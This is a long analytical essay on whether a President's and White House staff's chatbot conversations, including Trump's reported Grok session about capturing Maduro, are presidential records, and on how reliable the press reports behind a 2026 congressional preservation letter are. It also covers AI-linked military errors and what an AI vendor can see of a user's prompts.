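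Warrington's ban on deletion covered material saved to an official laptop or network, but a cloud chatbot may store its history only on the vendor's servers. The head of White House information technology told the court that a database archives texts sent from work phones, and that the White House still followed its old retention policy for electronic records. That policy may not capture conversations on a vendor's website, in which case someone would have to export them to preserve them.

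If Trump types a question about Venezuela into a chatbot on his personal phone, the exchange is still a presidential record, because the definition depends on what he was doing and not on who bought the phone. A question about his golf swing would be personal. If he asked about both in one conversation, the Presidential Records Act would treat the two parts separately.

This example is clearly a record, but it has some of the weakest protection. The government's lawyer conceded to Bates that records the President creates on a personal device would typically have historical value, that Warrington's instructions did not cover them, and that White House systems would not save them automatically. Bates's order also does not bind Trump. If Trump sent a screenshot to an aide, the aide would have to keep it. Otherwise, whether the record survived would depend on Trump and the chatbot company.

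**The President speaking to Grok on Musk's device or account.** Whether the Act applies here is much less certain. It covers recordings and documents, so there may be no record to preserve if Trump spoke to Grok and the app saved neither audio nor a transcript. Trump would still have a general duty under section 2203 to make sure his deliberations and decisions are adequately documented. An aide's note of the conversation could meet that duty.

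If the app did save a transcript, much could depend on who operated it. If Trump spoke directly into the app, he fairly clearly created those words, even if the device belonged to someone else. If Musk typed the questions and read out the answers, the log would look more like a visitor's own notes of a meeting, which the Act does not normally cover because the visitor is not on the President's staff. Lawyers for the challengers could argue that Trump "received" the answers by hearing them. The White House could reply that he received only speech, and that the document always belonged to Musk.

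Even if the transcript were a presidential record, the Act gives duties to the President and his staff and has no procedure for making a private visitor hand over a file. Bates noted that the National Archives does not appear to have its own enforcement power to pursue missing presidential records. The United States could sue to claim the transcript as its property, but the Justice Department, which would normally bring that lawsuit, says the Act is void.

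### The rule on unofficial accounts, and the National Archives' guidance

Congress added section 2209 to the Act in 2014 to deal with official business on private accounts. The section probably does not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. It applies to messaging accounts and defines electronic messages as email and other systems used for communicating between individuals, and a chatbot is not an individual in the ordinary sense. If the section did cover chatbots, a White House aide who used a personal ChatGPT account for work would have to copy the conversation to an official account within 20 days.

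Bates held the government to the plain words of section 2209 when it wanted an exception for unimportant texts, and the same approach counts against extending the section to cover chatbots. A supporter of the broader reading could point out that Congress wanted to stop official records from disappearing into private accounts, and that a personal chatbot account creates the same danger.

Grok might be a partial exception because people can use it through an X account, which can also send private messages to other people. A lawyer could argue that anyone who uses Grok that way is creating a record on an unofficial messaging account. The argument would not work for an account that can only talk to the chatbot, and it would be odd if the duty to save a conversation depended on which app someone used.

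If section 2209 does not apply, the conversation can still be a presidential record, but the White House has no firm deadline. It is left with section 2203, which requires the President to "take all such steps as may be necessary" to document his work and preserve the records, wording that lets him decide which steps are necessary.

The National Archives' guidance on records and AI is written for federal agencies. The White House could adopt the same practices but does not have to. The guidance is therefore more useful for judging how the Pentagon or the Treasury should treat a conversation with Grok than how Trump should treat his own.

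### What courts can enforce

Courts have been reluctant to supervise White House record keeping. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the D.C. Circuit held that judges may not review how a President manages his records while in office. He may destroy records after notifying the Archivist and waiting out any objection. In a second *Armstrong* decision in 1993, however, the court allowed judges to review written guidelines on what counts as a presidential record, because otherwise a White House could apply that label to anything it wanted to exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

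The closest precedent for chatbots is *CREW v. Trump*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2019. CREW had sued over reports that White House staff were using apps that delete messages after someone reads them. The court upheld the dismissal and warned judges against "micromanaging" the President's daily operations. An aide who used a chatbot set to erase conversations would create much the same problem, and an outside group would probably find it just as hard to get a judge to intervene.

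Bates could go further in 2026 because the administration had denied that the Act applied. A President who claims to be acting under the Act can rely on the discretion it gives him, but Trump's lawyers had given that up by saying that he was acting on his own constitutional authority. So if the administration loses its appeal and then announces that it will follow the Act, courts may have less room to supervise it than they have now.

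The 1993 decision suggests that a judge could review a rule that chatbot conversations are never presidential records, if the White House issued one. The 2019 decision suggests that a judge would not intervene if the White House issued a good rule and staff ignored it.

Trump himself is even harder to bind by court order. Courts generally do not order a President to carry out his official duties, and the D.C. Circuit has never tried to make one perform even a routine task. The challengers asked Bates to order White House aides to tell him whenever they knew that Trump had destroyed a record or failed to keep it. He refused, calling the idea unworkable and too intrusive.

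The Act leaves it largely to Congress to object when a President plans to destroy records. If the Archivist warns Congress of such a plan, it can protest or pass a law. But that works only if the President admits that the records exist and tells the Archivist before they disappear. Congress might first have to find out that a conversation on a private chatbot account took place.

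## The reports of September and October 2026 that prompted the letter

Raskin and Garcia relied mainly on three press reports: a September 18, 2026 CNN story about a Chinese ship, a Bloomberg investigation published the same day about a school in Iran, and an October 1 TIME profile of President Trump. They cited no witness or leaked document of their own. The key claims in all three reports come from unnamed sources.

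### Trump's session with Grok

Cortellessa interviewed the President in the Oval Office for *What Trump Has Built* (2026), but attributed the story about Grok to an unnamed official. Goddard reprinted the short passage the same day in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026).

Musk reportedly returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a "clandestine" meeting. Trump reportedly spent hours asking Grok questions about his presidency and legacy. At the time, he was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a repressive dictator with very little public support and predicted that many people in Venezuela would "likely celebrate" if he fell.

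Trump ordered the capture of Nicolás Maduro the following month. On January 3, 2026, he announced that American forces had carried out the operation in Caracas overnight "at my direction", according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). People celebrated in the streets, and Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

Cortellessa attributes Grok's answer to one official who was present, and his follow-up story on October 30 also credits the detail about the hours to an official who was present. He attributes Trump's admiration for Grok only to "officials", and the passage does not specify whether they attended the meeting or heard Trump talk about it later. It also omits the day of the meeting, whether Trump typed or spoke, and whose account and device he used.

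TIME's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). AFP's story about the letter, published four weeks later in The Korea Times, included no confirmation or denial from Trump or Musk.

Other outlets added to TIME's account as they repeated it. In the text posted by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, Raskin and Garcia's footnotes cite TIME, but for Grok's answer they cite a TechCrunch article headlined "Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Reportedly Encouraged Trump to Capture Venezuela's President". In TIME's account, Grok predicted how people would react but did not recommend any action. Makarychev (2026), in a Russian state newspaper article whose title translates as *Trump Consulted a Chatbot on How Best to Capture Maduro*, suggested that Trump had begun the boat strikes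 in September on a chatbot's advice. TIME did not report this, and the only conversation it described took place three months after the strikes began.

### How good the evidence is

TIME's account and the reaction to it involve several separate claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Claim | Public evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Trump used Grok at a meeting with Musk in December 2025 | One unnamed official who was present | Fairly good |
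| He used it for hours | The same kind of source, with no log or schedule | Fair |
| He asked how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture | One unnamed official, who also gave the gist of the answer | Fair |
| The answer influenced his decision to capture Maduro | Only the order of events | Very weak |
| Someone entered classified information | None | None |

The meeting is the easiest part to believe. Cortellessa had enough access to the White House to interview the President, his source claimed to have been in the room, and the story is specific enough that Trump or Musk could easily have denied it. TIME also stood by it after the letter made it a political issue. But a single witness may exaggerate or misremember, and an anonymous one risks little by doing so. "Hours" could mean two hours of questions, or a long meeting in which someone kept going back to a phone.

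The exchange about Venezuela is also plausible, but that is weak evidence that the account is accurate. Maduro's unpopularity was common knowledge, and most chatbots would probably have given a similar answer. An official trying to reconstruct a chatbot's answer from memory would probably have come up with something similar too. A saved transcript would show the actual wording, including any warnings from Grok and any follow-up questions from Trump.

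Very little suggests that the answer influenced the decision. AFP noted that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, and TIME did not claim that it had. Trump already assumed a capture in his question, so he had thought of one before Grok answered. He described the raid in January as an assault by air, land and sea on a heavily fortified compound. The military must have spent a long time planning that, and had probably begun before the Oval Office meeting.

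A weaker kind of influence is harder to rule out. A President who worries that Venezuelans will resent an American raid might be more willing to order one if a chatbot tells him they will celebrate. The report that he found Grok ingenious does not show that this happened, because he reportedly formed that opinion after the raid. It is better evidence that he might trust Grok next time.

He may have been too impressed. Grok's prediction that "many" Venezuelans would "likely" celebrate was loose enough to be true even if most did not. Raskin and Garcia write that the people celebrating were exiles in the United States, who had more reason to be pleased and less to fear than people in Caracas. Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over after the capture, so Venezuelans at home did not get a new government. One correct guess about a hated ruler is little evidence of how Grok would do on a harder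 question, such as whether the army would fight or who would end up in charge.

Nobody has reported that Trump, Musk or anyone else entered classified information, and the question about Venezuela did not require any. This is only somewhat reassuring. The question would still have been sensitive coming from the President, because anyone who saw it would have learned that he was considering seizing a foreign leader, a few weeks before he did so. The public also knows of only one specific question from a session that reportedly lasted hours.

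### The Chinese ship

CNN's story is about a military analyst, not Trump's own use of chatbots. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), a false intelligence report produced with the help of AI circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

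The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the material on board. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a Substack post summarizing CNN's story, adds that the chatbot had combined public shipping data with classified intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report.

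If that is right, the second step may have done as much harm as the first, because officers tend to assume that a conclusion in the usual format of a finished report has already been checked. They would probably ask someone to check it if they read instead that "a chatbot thinks this might be nuclear equipment".

The military started preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long extract from CNN's story that shows how many people vouched for each part:

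- Four sources said that the military had made plans to intercept the vessel.
- Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it.
- One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air.
- One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Commanders called off the operation. Nobody boarded the ship, and there were no reported casualties.

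A human check did catch the mistake, but very late. The analyst evidently missed it, as did whoever passed the report on or began planning the interception. It is unclear what made officials look again. The system was perhaps safer than it sounds if this was a routine step before any boarding, but the United States was lucky if they looked again because one officer happened to be suspicious.

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions, and that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. Brittiney V writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not comment, and that CNN did not name the chatbot or establish whether it was commercial or built for the government. Without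 knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot confused two similar pieces of industrial equipment or invented something absurd.

The evidence is still better than for the Oval Office session, because several sources agreed on the main events. The claim about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with only an angry protest, though it is easy to see why someone involved would have been frightened.

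Pentagon officials still defend using AI in this kind of work. They told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China or another adversary that uses AI to keep an advantage. In January, Hegseth had published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The ship case raises a problem for that policy, because those barriers presumably include people who check reports.

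### The Iranian school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan summary of Bloomberg's investigation, puts the toll at more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a higher toll of at least 175, and Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* put it at about 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to 12. Raskin and Garcia cite the figure of at least 123 children.

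Trump at first publicly blamed Iran for the strike, according to Erfan, but by March 11 a Pentagon inquiry had attributed it to a US "targeting error", Turse reported. Nobody now seriously disputes that the missiles were American, but there is still disagreement about how much of the error was due to AI.

The Minab school strike stemmed from an outdated intelligence record. The military had once classed the site as an Iranian military facility. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that nobody adequately updated the record after the site became a school. A "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

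One analyst had noticed the change years before the war. According to Shafirko (2026), whose article for Russian state television summarizes a June Bloomberg report, the analyst entered a note about it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't connected to the military's official database for choosing targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

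When the war started, Central Command created coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to CNN sources cited by Air Force Times. The same article relays a Washington Post report that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. That is roughly one every 86 seconds. Many teams were working at once, and planners had presumably prepared much of the list in advance, but the pace cannot have left much time to consider a single building in Minab.

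Kalinin (2026), in an article whose title translates as *A Failure of Intelligence and Technology*, identifies the AI system in Bloomberg's account as Maven, the military's main targeting platform. Maven combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps staff pick out targets. It is not a chatbot, although such a platform can include a language model.

Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review, listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology" as causes. The staffing cuts were in the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military was using AI for work that had previously taken human analysts hours. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes too far, because some officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has published no such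 conclusion.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign blamed humans rather than AI. A stale database would also have misled an analyst working without AI.

The two accounts are closer than they look, since people decided to rely on the software. An analyst with a few hours and a recent satellite image might well have noticed a school and caught the mistake, but the review reportedly found problems with both the age of the images and the supply of analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon program that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had been declining as a career for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs, according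 to The Decoder. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The Pentagon's main answer has been that humans made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and that people approved the strike, according to Particle.news. That may well be true, but an officer can approve a strike on a building that the database lists as a military site without anyone checking what the building is now. A central question in the inquiries became whether a person had verified this target, and Air Force Times reported that those asking were still waiting for an official explanation.

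There is strong evidence that the United States hit the school because of bad intelligence. The evidence that heavy use of AI made the mistake more likely is reasonable, but it depends on officials' descriptions of a document the public cannot read. There is no good public evidence that a chatbot advised anyone to hit the school.

### Whether Grok played a part in either case

AFP observed that neither episode shows that Grok was involved. CNN did not identify the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo, and Bloomberg's findings about the school relate to Maven and the military's general dependence on AI.

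The chatbot that reporters have linked to the Iran campaign is a competitor, Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that two sources confirmed the military used Claude in the opening attack, despite Trump's recent ban on Anthropic's products. The Pentagon did not explain exactly what Claude was doing, and no public evidence links it to the choice of the school.

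Grok may still have had a part in the war. Chen (2026), in *Trump Used Grok on Maduro Before US Capture Operation*, writes that the Pentagon added a government version of Grok to its networks in January 2026. Makarychev writes that in June the head of the Pentagon's AI office said the military had used that version in carrying out strikes. Neither article is a strong source, and neither connects Grok to the ship or the school.

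Albergotti also mentions earlier reports that the military used Claude to help capture Maduro. If those reports are right, the military used a different company's chatbot from the one Trump asked how Venezuelans would react to the operation.

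## The letter of October 28, 2026: what it asked and why

In their letter, Raskin and Garcia asked Trump a question, told him to preserve certain records and requested a briefing. Only the instruction to preserve records rested on a legal duty.

### The question and the preservation request

In the text that House Judiciary Committee Democrats posted, Raskin and Garcia first ask whether Trump has been seeking Grok's advice to help him carry out his official duties. A plain yes or no would have been useful because the public account of the Oval Office session came from an unnamed official. But the word "advice" was ambiguous, so Trump could have said no and meant only that he asked Grok a question and ignored the answer.

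The preservation request comes in the next sentence, which begins "If so". Read literally, the phrase makes the duty to keep records depend on whether Trump took advice from Grok, a condition the Act doesn't contain. An aide who used Claude to summarize a trade bill would have to keep the exchange even if Trump had never used Grok. The lawmakers probably meant the phrase only as a transition, since the rest of the sentence covers every chatbot and includes Trump's staff and advisers in the Executive Office of the President.

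The request covers only exchanges on official business, not private conversations, as Antipov (2026) points out in an article for the Russian site SecurityLab whose title translates as *Trump Asked Grok About the Capture of Maduro*.

A more serious problem is that the request, read strictly, might not cover the session that prompted it. It applies to prompts that Trump, his staff or his advisers "submitted". If Musk held the phone and typed the questions, he submitted them, and the letter calls him a former adviser.

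The lawmakers also treat the whole Executive Office as if one law governed it, but some of its offices, such as the Office of Management and Budget, create federal records rather than presidential ones. The difference matters little in practice because both laws require preservation. In August, Garcia had already written to 40 agencies and the National Archives about the Federal Records Act, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records* (2026). He reminded them that the act covers messages on apps like Signal.

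Raskin and Garcia addressed the October letter to Trump alone. A year earlier, while investigating officials' use of unauthorized messaging platforms, Garcia and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia had written to the chief financial officer of X Corp., Musk's social media company, and given formal notice that the company must not alter or delete anything relevant (Garcia and Subramanyam 2025). A similar notice to xAI would have made sense in 2026, because xAI may hold the only copy of the session with Grok. A company also has more reason than a President to take such a notice seriously, because a future committee could subpoena it and it would have no executive privilege of its own to claim.

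Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk (2026), lawyers who advise companies, called such letters "a harbinger for the subpoenas to come" in *Advice For Responding To Minority Preservation Letters*, and a signal that Democrats would remember who had ignored them. The letter to Trump fits that description because Raskin and Garcia were in line to chair their committees if their party won the House, as Cortellessa noted.

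The request may also have had a more immediate effect on White House staff. Destroying government records is a crime only if someone does it willfully. An aide who had read the letter could not easily claim later that they had never thought a chatbot conversation might be a government record.

### What the lawmakers wanted the briefing to cover

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing from a White House representative by 5 p.m. on November 11, Veterans Day. They chose the date to give their committees time for "appropriate legislative and remedial actions", in Wilkinson's paraphrase. As members of the minority, they could take very little such action before January. But courts expect a congressional inquiry to serve a legislative purpose, so they had good reason to state that purpose in writing before an election that might make them chairmen.

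A closed session would have let officials discuss security measures without revealing them to foreign intelligence services. It would also have kept the answers from the public, which is somewhat inconsistent with the lawmakers' claim that Americans have a right to know.

A social media post that appears in Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) counts ten demands for the briefing. The lawmakers' announcement and the press coverage describe these topics:

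1. The President's own use of chatbots, which House Oversight Committee Democrats mention first in their summary of the request. An answer would establish whether the session with Grok happened and whether Trump made a habit of it. The lawmakers also questioned whether he had consulted Grok in front of people from outside the government, including Musk, according to Tech Times UK.
2. Retention policies for prompts and outputs, reported by Wilkinson. Antipov adds that the lawmakers asked about logs of chatbot use. An answer would show whether the White House saves chatbot conversations automatically or leaves that to each aide.
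3. Contracts with vendors, also in Wilkinson's account. The answer would identify the companies that the White House pays and the products it gets. If it had no agreement with xAI that covered Trump's staff, he presumably used somebody's ordinary account.
4. Systems for detecting violations of the rules, again from Wilkinson. This would reveal whether the White House would even notice an aide using a forbidden chatbot. Monitoring software on an official laptop can catch that, but it can't see what someone types into a personal phone.
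5. Cybersecurity safeguards. Wilkinson lists these together with controls on access to data, and Antipov mentions security checks. An answer would show whether anyone tested the chatbots before staff started using them, and against what standard.
6. Limits on entering classified information, which The Korea Times reported. The White House could easily reply that its rules forbid this. It would be more informative to learn whether staff have a chatbot on a classified network. If they don't, an official who wants AI's help with a secret plan has no permitted way to get it, and may be tempted to put a vague version of the question to a public chatbot.
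7. Staff training, which appears in Antipov's account. The answer would reveal whether anyone had told aides that a chatbot conversation can be a presidential record.
8. Access by outside companies to White House conversations, reported by The Korea Times. The post in Tech Times UK mentions subcontractors as well as vendors. This would give some idea of how many people outside the government could have seen a question from the President.
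9. The use of prompts to train AI models, reported by Tech Times UK. An answer would show whether a company could go on benefiting from White House prompts after the conversation ended.
10. Past incidents that raised concerns, as Wilkinson puts it. Antipov describes these as cases in which AI may have exposed information. The White House would have to say what had actually gone wrong, whereas it could answer most of the other questions by describing its rules.

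The contracts would probably be the most useful item on this list. An AI company's agreement with a large customer normally covers how long the company stores conversations, who may read them and whether it may train on them, so the contracts could answer several of these questions. The White House could also show lawmakers a contract without describing anything the President had said. It would have much stronger grounds for refusing to discuss his conversations, since a President can claim executive privilege over the advice he receives.

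### Consulting Grok but not Congress

Raskin and Garcia gave three reasons for their concern. The duty to keep records does not depend on these reasons, because the Act covers records whether or not their contents are alarming. The reasons matter more for the briefing, which Trump was free to refuse.

Their first complaint is that he consulted Grok, but not Congress, about military action in Venezuela. They say he bypassed Congress's constitutional power to declare war and brought an easily manipulated, error-prone technology into foreign policy.

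These are two separate complaints. If Trump needed approval from Congress to attack Venezuela, he needed it whether or not he consulted Grok. And a vote in Congress would not have improved any bad advice Grok gave. The lawmakers' contrast makes Grok sound like a substitute for Congress, but nobody has reported that Trump treated it as one. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react, which a President might ask an adviser whether or not he planned to seek a vote.

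The administration could also reply that presidents of both parties have ordered military operations without a vote in Congress. Many scholars think those presidents were wrong, but the dispute began long before chatbots existed.

The lawmakers' complaint about errors is stronger, though their evidence for it is uneven. In their first example, an analyst reportedly trusted a chatbot that had misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. This supports their complaint well because it shows that a chatbot's mistake can get far through the military before anyone catches it. Their claim that intercepting the ship could "easily" have led to war with China is their own judgment, and perhaps a pessimistic one.

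Their second example, the American strike on the Iranian school, involved a targeting platform, not a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a President asks Grok a question.

Neither case involved predicting public reaction. How well a chatbot identifies cargo may not indicate how well it summarizes what people think of a dictator. The lawmakers needed evidence about political forecasts but cited none.

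Raskin and Garcia also write with more certainty as the letter goes on. On the first page, they say Trump "reportedly" sought the chatbot's advice. On the second, they tell him "you consulted Grok", and a little later that "we discover" he sought advice on the operation. They offer no new evidence in between. Some news coverage went further. Kimmins (2026), in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*, wrote that the lawmakers were responding to reporting that suggested the Grok sessions had inspired the operation, which is more than TIME had claimed.

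The lawmakers did not need to overstate it, because even a fair chance that a President relied on a chatbot before sending troops into another country gives historians and future officials good reason to want the transcript, whether the advice was bad, sensible or irrelevant. The lawmakers are more careful about the administration's other decisions, including the war on Iran, writing that the public deserves to know what advice AI gave "to the extent" that overreliance on it was to blame.

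### Security

Second, Raskin and Garcia argue that "the unsecured use of AI chatbots by you and your closest advisors" creates acute risks to national security, and that preserving the prompts would help future administrations avoid the same vulnerabilities.

The letter's weak point is the word "unsecured", because neither the lawmakers nor TIME identified the device Trump used, the account he was logged in to or the contract that covered it. The word could be quite unfair if he used a government version of Grok on a White House computer, but it would be about right if Musk passed him a phone with the ordinary app open. The lawmakers asked the White House for a briefing on its contracts and safeguards, so they were assuming something they were still trying to find out.

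They also give no example of Trump's closest advisers using a chatbot. It would be surprising if none did, given how many people use chatbots at work, but the Oval Office story is about Trump.

The lawmakers cite examples of carelessness elsewhere, beginning with Hegseth, who they say used unsecured channels to tell his wife, brother and personal lawyer about impending strikes. Their source is a 2025 New York Times article about a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In the headline, Hegseth is only "said to have" shared the details.

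That episode, which did not involve a chatbot, is relevant mainly as evidence that a senior official in this administration will use a convenient app for sensitive work, which makes it easier to believe that others would do the same with Grok. The lawmakers do not compare how Signal and chatbots handle messages. Signal encrypts messages so that its operator cannot read them, and the problem with Hegseth's chat was that he reportedly shared military plans with people who should not have seen them. A cloud chatbot normally has to process questions in readable form on the company's servers. In that respect, asking a chatbot about a military operation could be riskier than discussing it on Signal.

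Raskin and Garcia next complain that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets, lets Americans bet on military invasions. They write that a US soldier "used" classified information to place large bets on Maduro's removal through Polymarket, one of these markets. They cite an April 2026 Justice Department press release, which announced that prosecutors had charged a soldier with doing this, so the letter again states as fact what its source presents as an allegation.

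This case has even less to do with chatbots, because a soldier who already knows a secret does not need Grok to bet on it. But it does show that advance knowledge of the operation was worth money. An employee at an AI company who saw the President asking about Maduro's capture could have placed the same bet. That might have made a decent argument, but the lawmakers mention the soldier without making it.

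Their last example is Musk's business in China, which they describe as one of Maduro's closest allies. They cite a Newsweek report on how much Musk's car company, Tesla, depends on the country. Tesla's revenue there was $4.7 billion between April and June 2026, about 17 percent of its total for the quarter.

Musk has a lot to lose if the Chinese government turns against him. But this would have endangered the operation only if he learned of the plan and told someone in China, willingly or under pressure, and that person warned Maduro. The lawmakers offer no evidence for any of these steps except perhaps the first. Musk was reportedly in the room and could have learned of Trump's interest in capturing Maduro by listening. If his ties to China are a security problem, the main mistake was discussing the subject in front of him, which even a perfectly secure chatbot would not have prevented.

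Raskin and Garcia leave a better example out of their security argument. According to Antipov, it emerged in January 2026 that the head of the US government's cyber defense agency had uploaded official documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The lawmakers were worried about exactly this use of commercial chatbots with government material.

### Influence by a chatbot's owner

Raskin and Garcia's third argument is that chatbots expose the country to "malign influence" from unaccountable people. They say that a chatbot's designers can make it serve their own commercial, political or personal interests, that Musk has already done this with Grok, and that he could therefore influence a President who takes Grok's advice.

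The first step is sound because a company decides how to train its chatbot and what standing instructions to give it, and users normally cannot check either. The lawmakers support the second step with Grok's two best-known scandals, the antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the sexualized images some months later.

The images are poor evidence that xAI plans to sway a President's foreign policy. The lawmakers say that Musk reportedly told engineers to embrace sexualized material, and that Grok then generated millions of such images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. The numbers match an estimate by researchers that Senator Warren's office quoted in a letter to Hegseth. They are appalling, and they show how little care xAI took. But xAI's failure was in not stopping users from doing harm, and a company can be reckless about that without having any such plan.

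The July posts are more relevant. According to the letter, Musk had adjusted Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" answers because he disliked some of its factual ones. If so, an owner changed a chatbot's political slant to suit his own opinions. Musk presumably did not want Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", which suggests that xAI had rather crude control over Grok's politics at the time. It is some comfort that crude changes are easy to spot, but a subtler one could mislead a President who never noticed it.

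To connect Musk to the posts, the lawmakers quote Grok's responses to users, which said that "Elon's recent tweaks" had weakened its "woke filters". This is weak evidence because chatbots cannot reliably explain their own behavior, and Grok may have been repeating what people on X were already writing about it. It is also odd for Raskin and Garcia to rely on Grok's explanation just after describing this kind of technology as "demonstrably error-prone".

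The third step has the least support. Nobody has shown that Musk or xAI altered Grok's answers to Trump about Venezuela, and the answer it reportedly gave was conventional. Musk also had easier ways to influence Trump. He had worked for Trump and, by TIME's account, was in the Oval Office while Trump questioned Grok, so he could have told Trump his opinion directly.

A chatbot could still add to that. Trump knows that Musk has his own interests and can discount his opinions accordingly. He might not discount a chatbot's answer, which can look like a neutral summary even if Musk's company has shaped it. Millions of people could be getting the same slanted answers, including the aides Trump would ask for a second opinion. This is the most worrying version of the argument, and it applies to every AI company, not only Musk's.

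Near the end of their argument, Raskin and Garcia write that Americans have a right to know if Trump relies on a "Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot", if the military killed schoolchildren because of a chatbot's faulty advice, or if an "unelected oligarch" influences policy through his AI. None of these is strictly an accusation, because each begins with "if", but many readers will remember the one about the schoolchildren as an accusation. That claim also introduces a chatbot that Bloomberg's findings did not mention.

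The records that the lawmakers told Trump to keep would do little to help detect this kind of influence. A transcript would show Grok's answers to him, but not whether xAI had biased them. To determine that, investigators would need to know which version of Grok he used and what standing instructions it had that day, and then ask it the same questions again. xAI would have that information, but Raskin and Garcia did not address their letter to the company.

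## What an AI company can see of White House queries

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can normally read whatever people type into it. Its terms with the customer determine what it may do with that text. The White House's terms are not public, so Raskin and Garcia's question about outside access could have several answers. The government can completely prevent the company from seeing queries only by running the model on computers the government controls.

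### The path of one prompt

Suppose an aide in the West Wing opens the Grok app on a phone and types, "How would Venezuelans react if we captured Maduro?"

Before the aide sends the question, anyone looking at the phone's screen can read it, and spyware on the phone can capture it. If the phone belongs to the government, government IT staff may also have monitoring software on it.

The app attaches the question to an account, so xAI can see whose login it is. Anyone else who has the password can open the chat history on another device. xAI now publishes its terms under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The consumer edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, lets the company import data from people who log in through X, including their location, posts and earlier Grok conversations there. In April, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) required users to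 opt in to this.

The consumer terms also forbid users to let anyone else use their account. If Trump asked his questions through Musk's account, that broke the rule, though xAI would be unlikely to enforce it against Musk. In that case, the company's records would show the questions about Maduro as coming from Musk.

Next, the phone and xAI's server agree on a secret key, which the phone uses to encrypt the question before sending it over the internet. Anyone in between, such as the mobile network or the owner of the wifi, can tell that the phone contacted Grok, and when, but cannot read the question. xAI can read it because its server has the key. "Encryption in transit" therefore protects a prompt from eavesdroppers but not from the company. On Signal, by contrast, messages are encrypted all the way to the other person's phone.

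The server needs the readable text to produce an answer. Its software splits the question into short pieces and converts them into numbers, which the model uses to calculate a reply. An engineer with enough access to the servers could in principle read the question at this point, though most employees presumably don't have that access. The model is trained on the conversation only if the company later adds it to its training data.

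Grok can also search the web and public posts on X before it answers, as xAI (2025) explained to consumers. When it does, some version of the aide's question may reach another company as a search query.

xAI stores the question and the answer so that the aide can return to the conversation. Companies usually encrypt stored data as well, which helps if someone steals a disk, but the company normally holds the keys. Some of the storage may belong to someone else. In July 2026 one of xAI's products was sending customers' files to space that the company controlled on Google's cloud, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

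Besides the conversation, xAI may log technical details such as which device the aide used and how they used the app. Under the consumer terms, xAI owns this usage data and may share analysis of it with other companies.

Automated filters check conversations for abuse, and authorized employees may read them. A filter might flag a question about seizing a foreign president, so a person could be more likely to read it than most other questions.

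According to an unofficial copy of an xAI trust statement, the company backs up critical databases daily, which creates further copies of the data, and keeps data-access logs for 365 days. If this is accurate and the logs cover consumer chats, a record of an employee opening a conversation in December 2025 would expire in December 2026.

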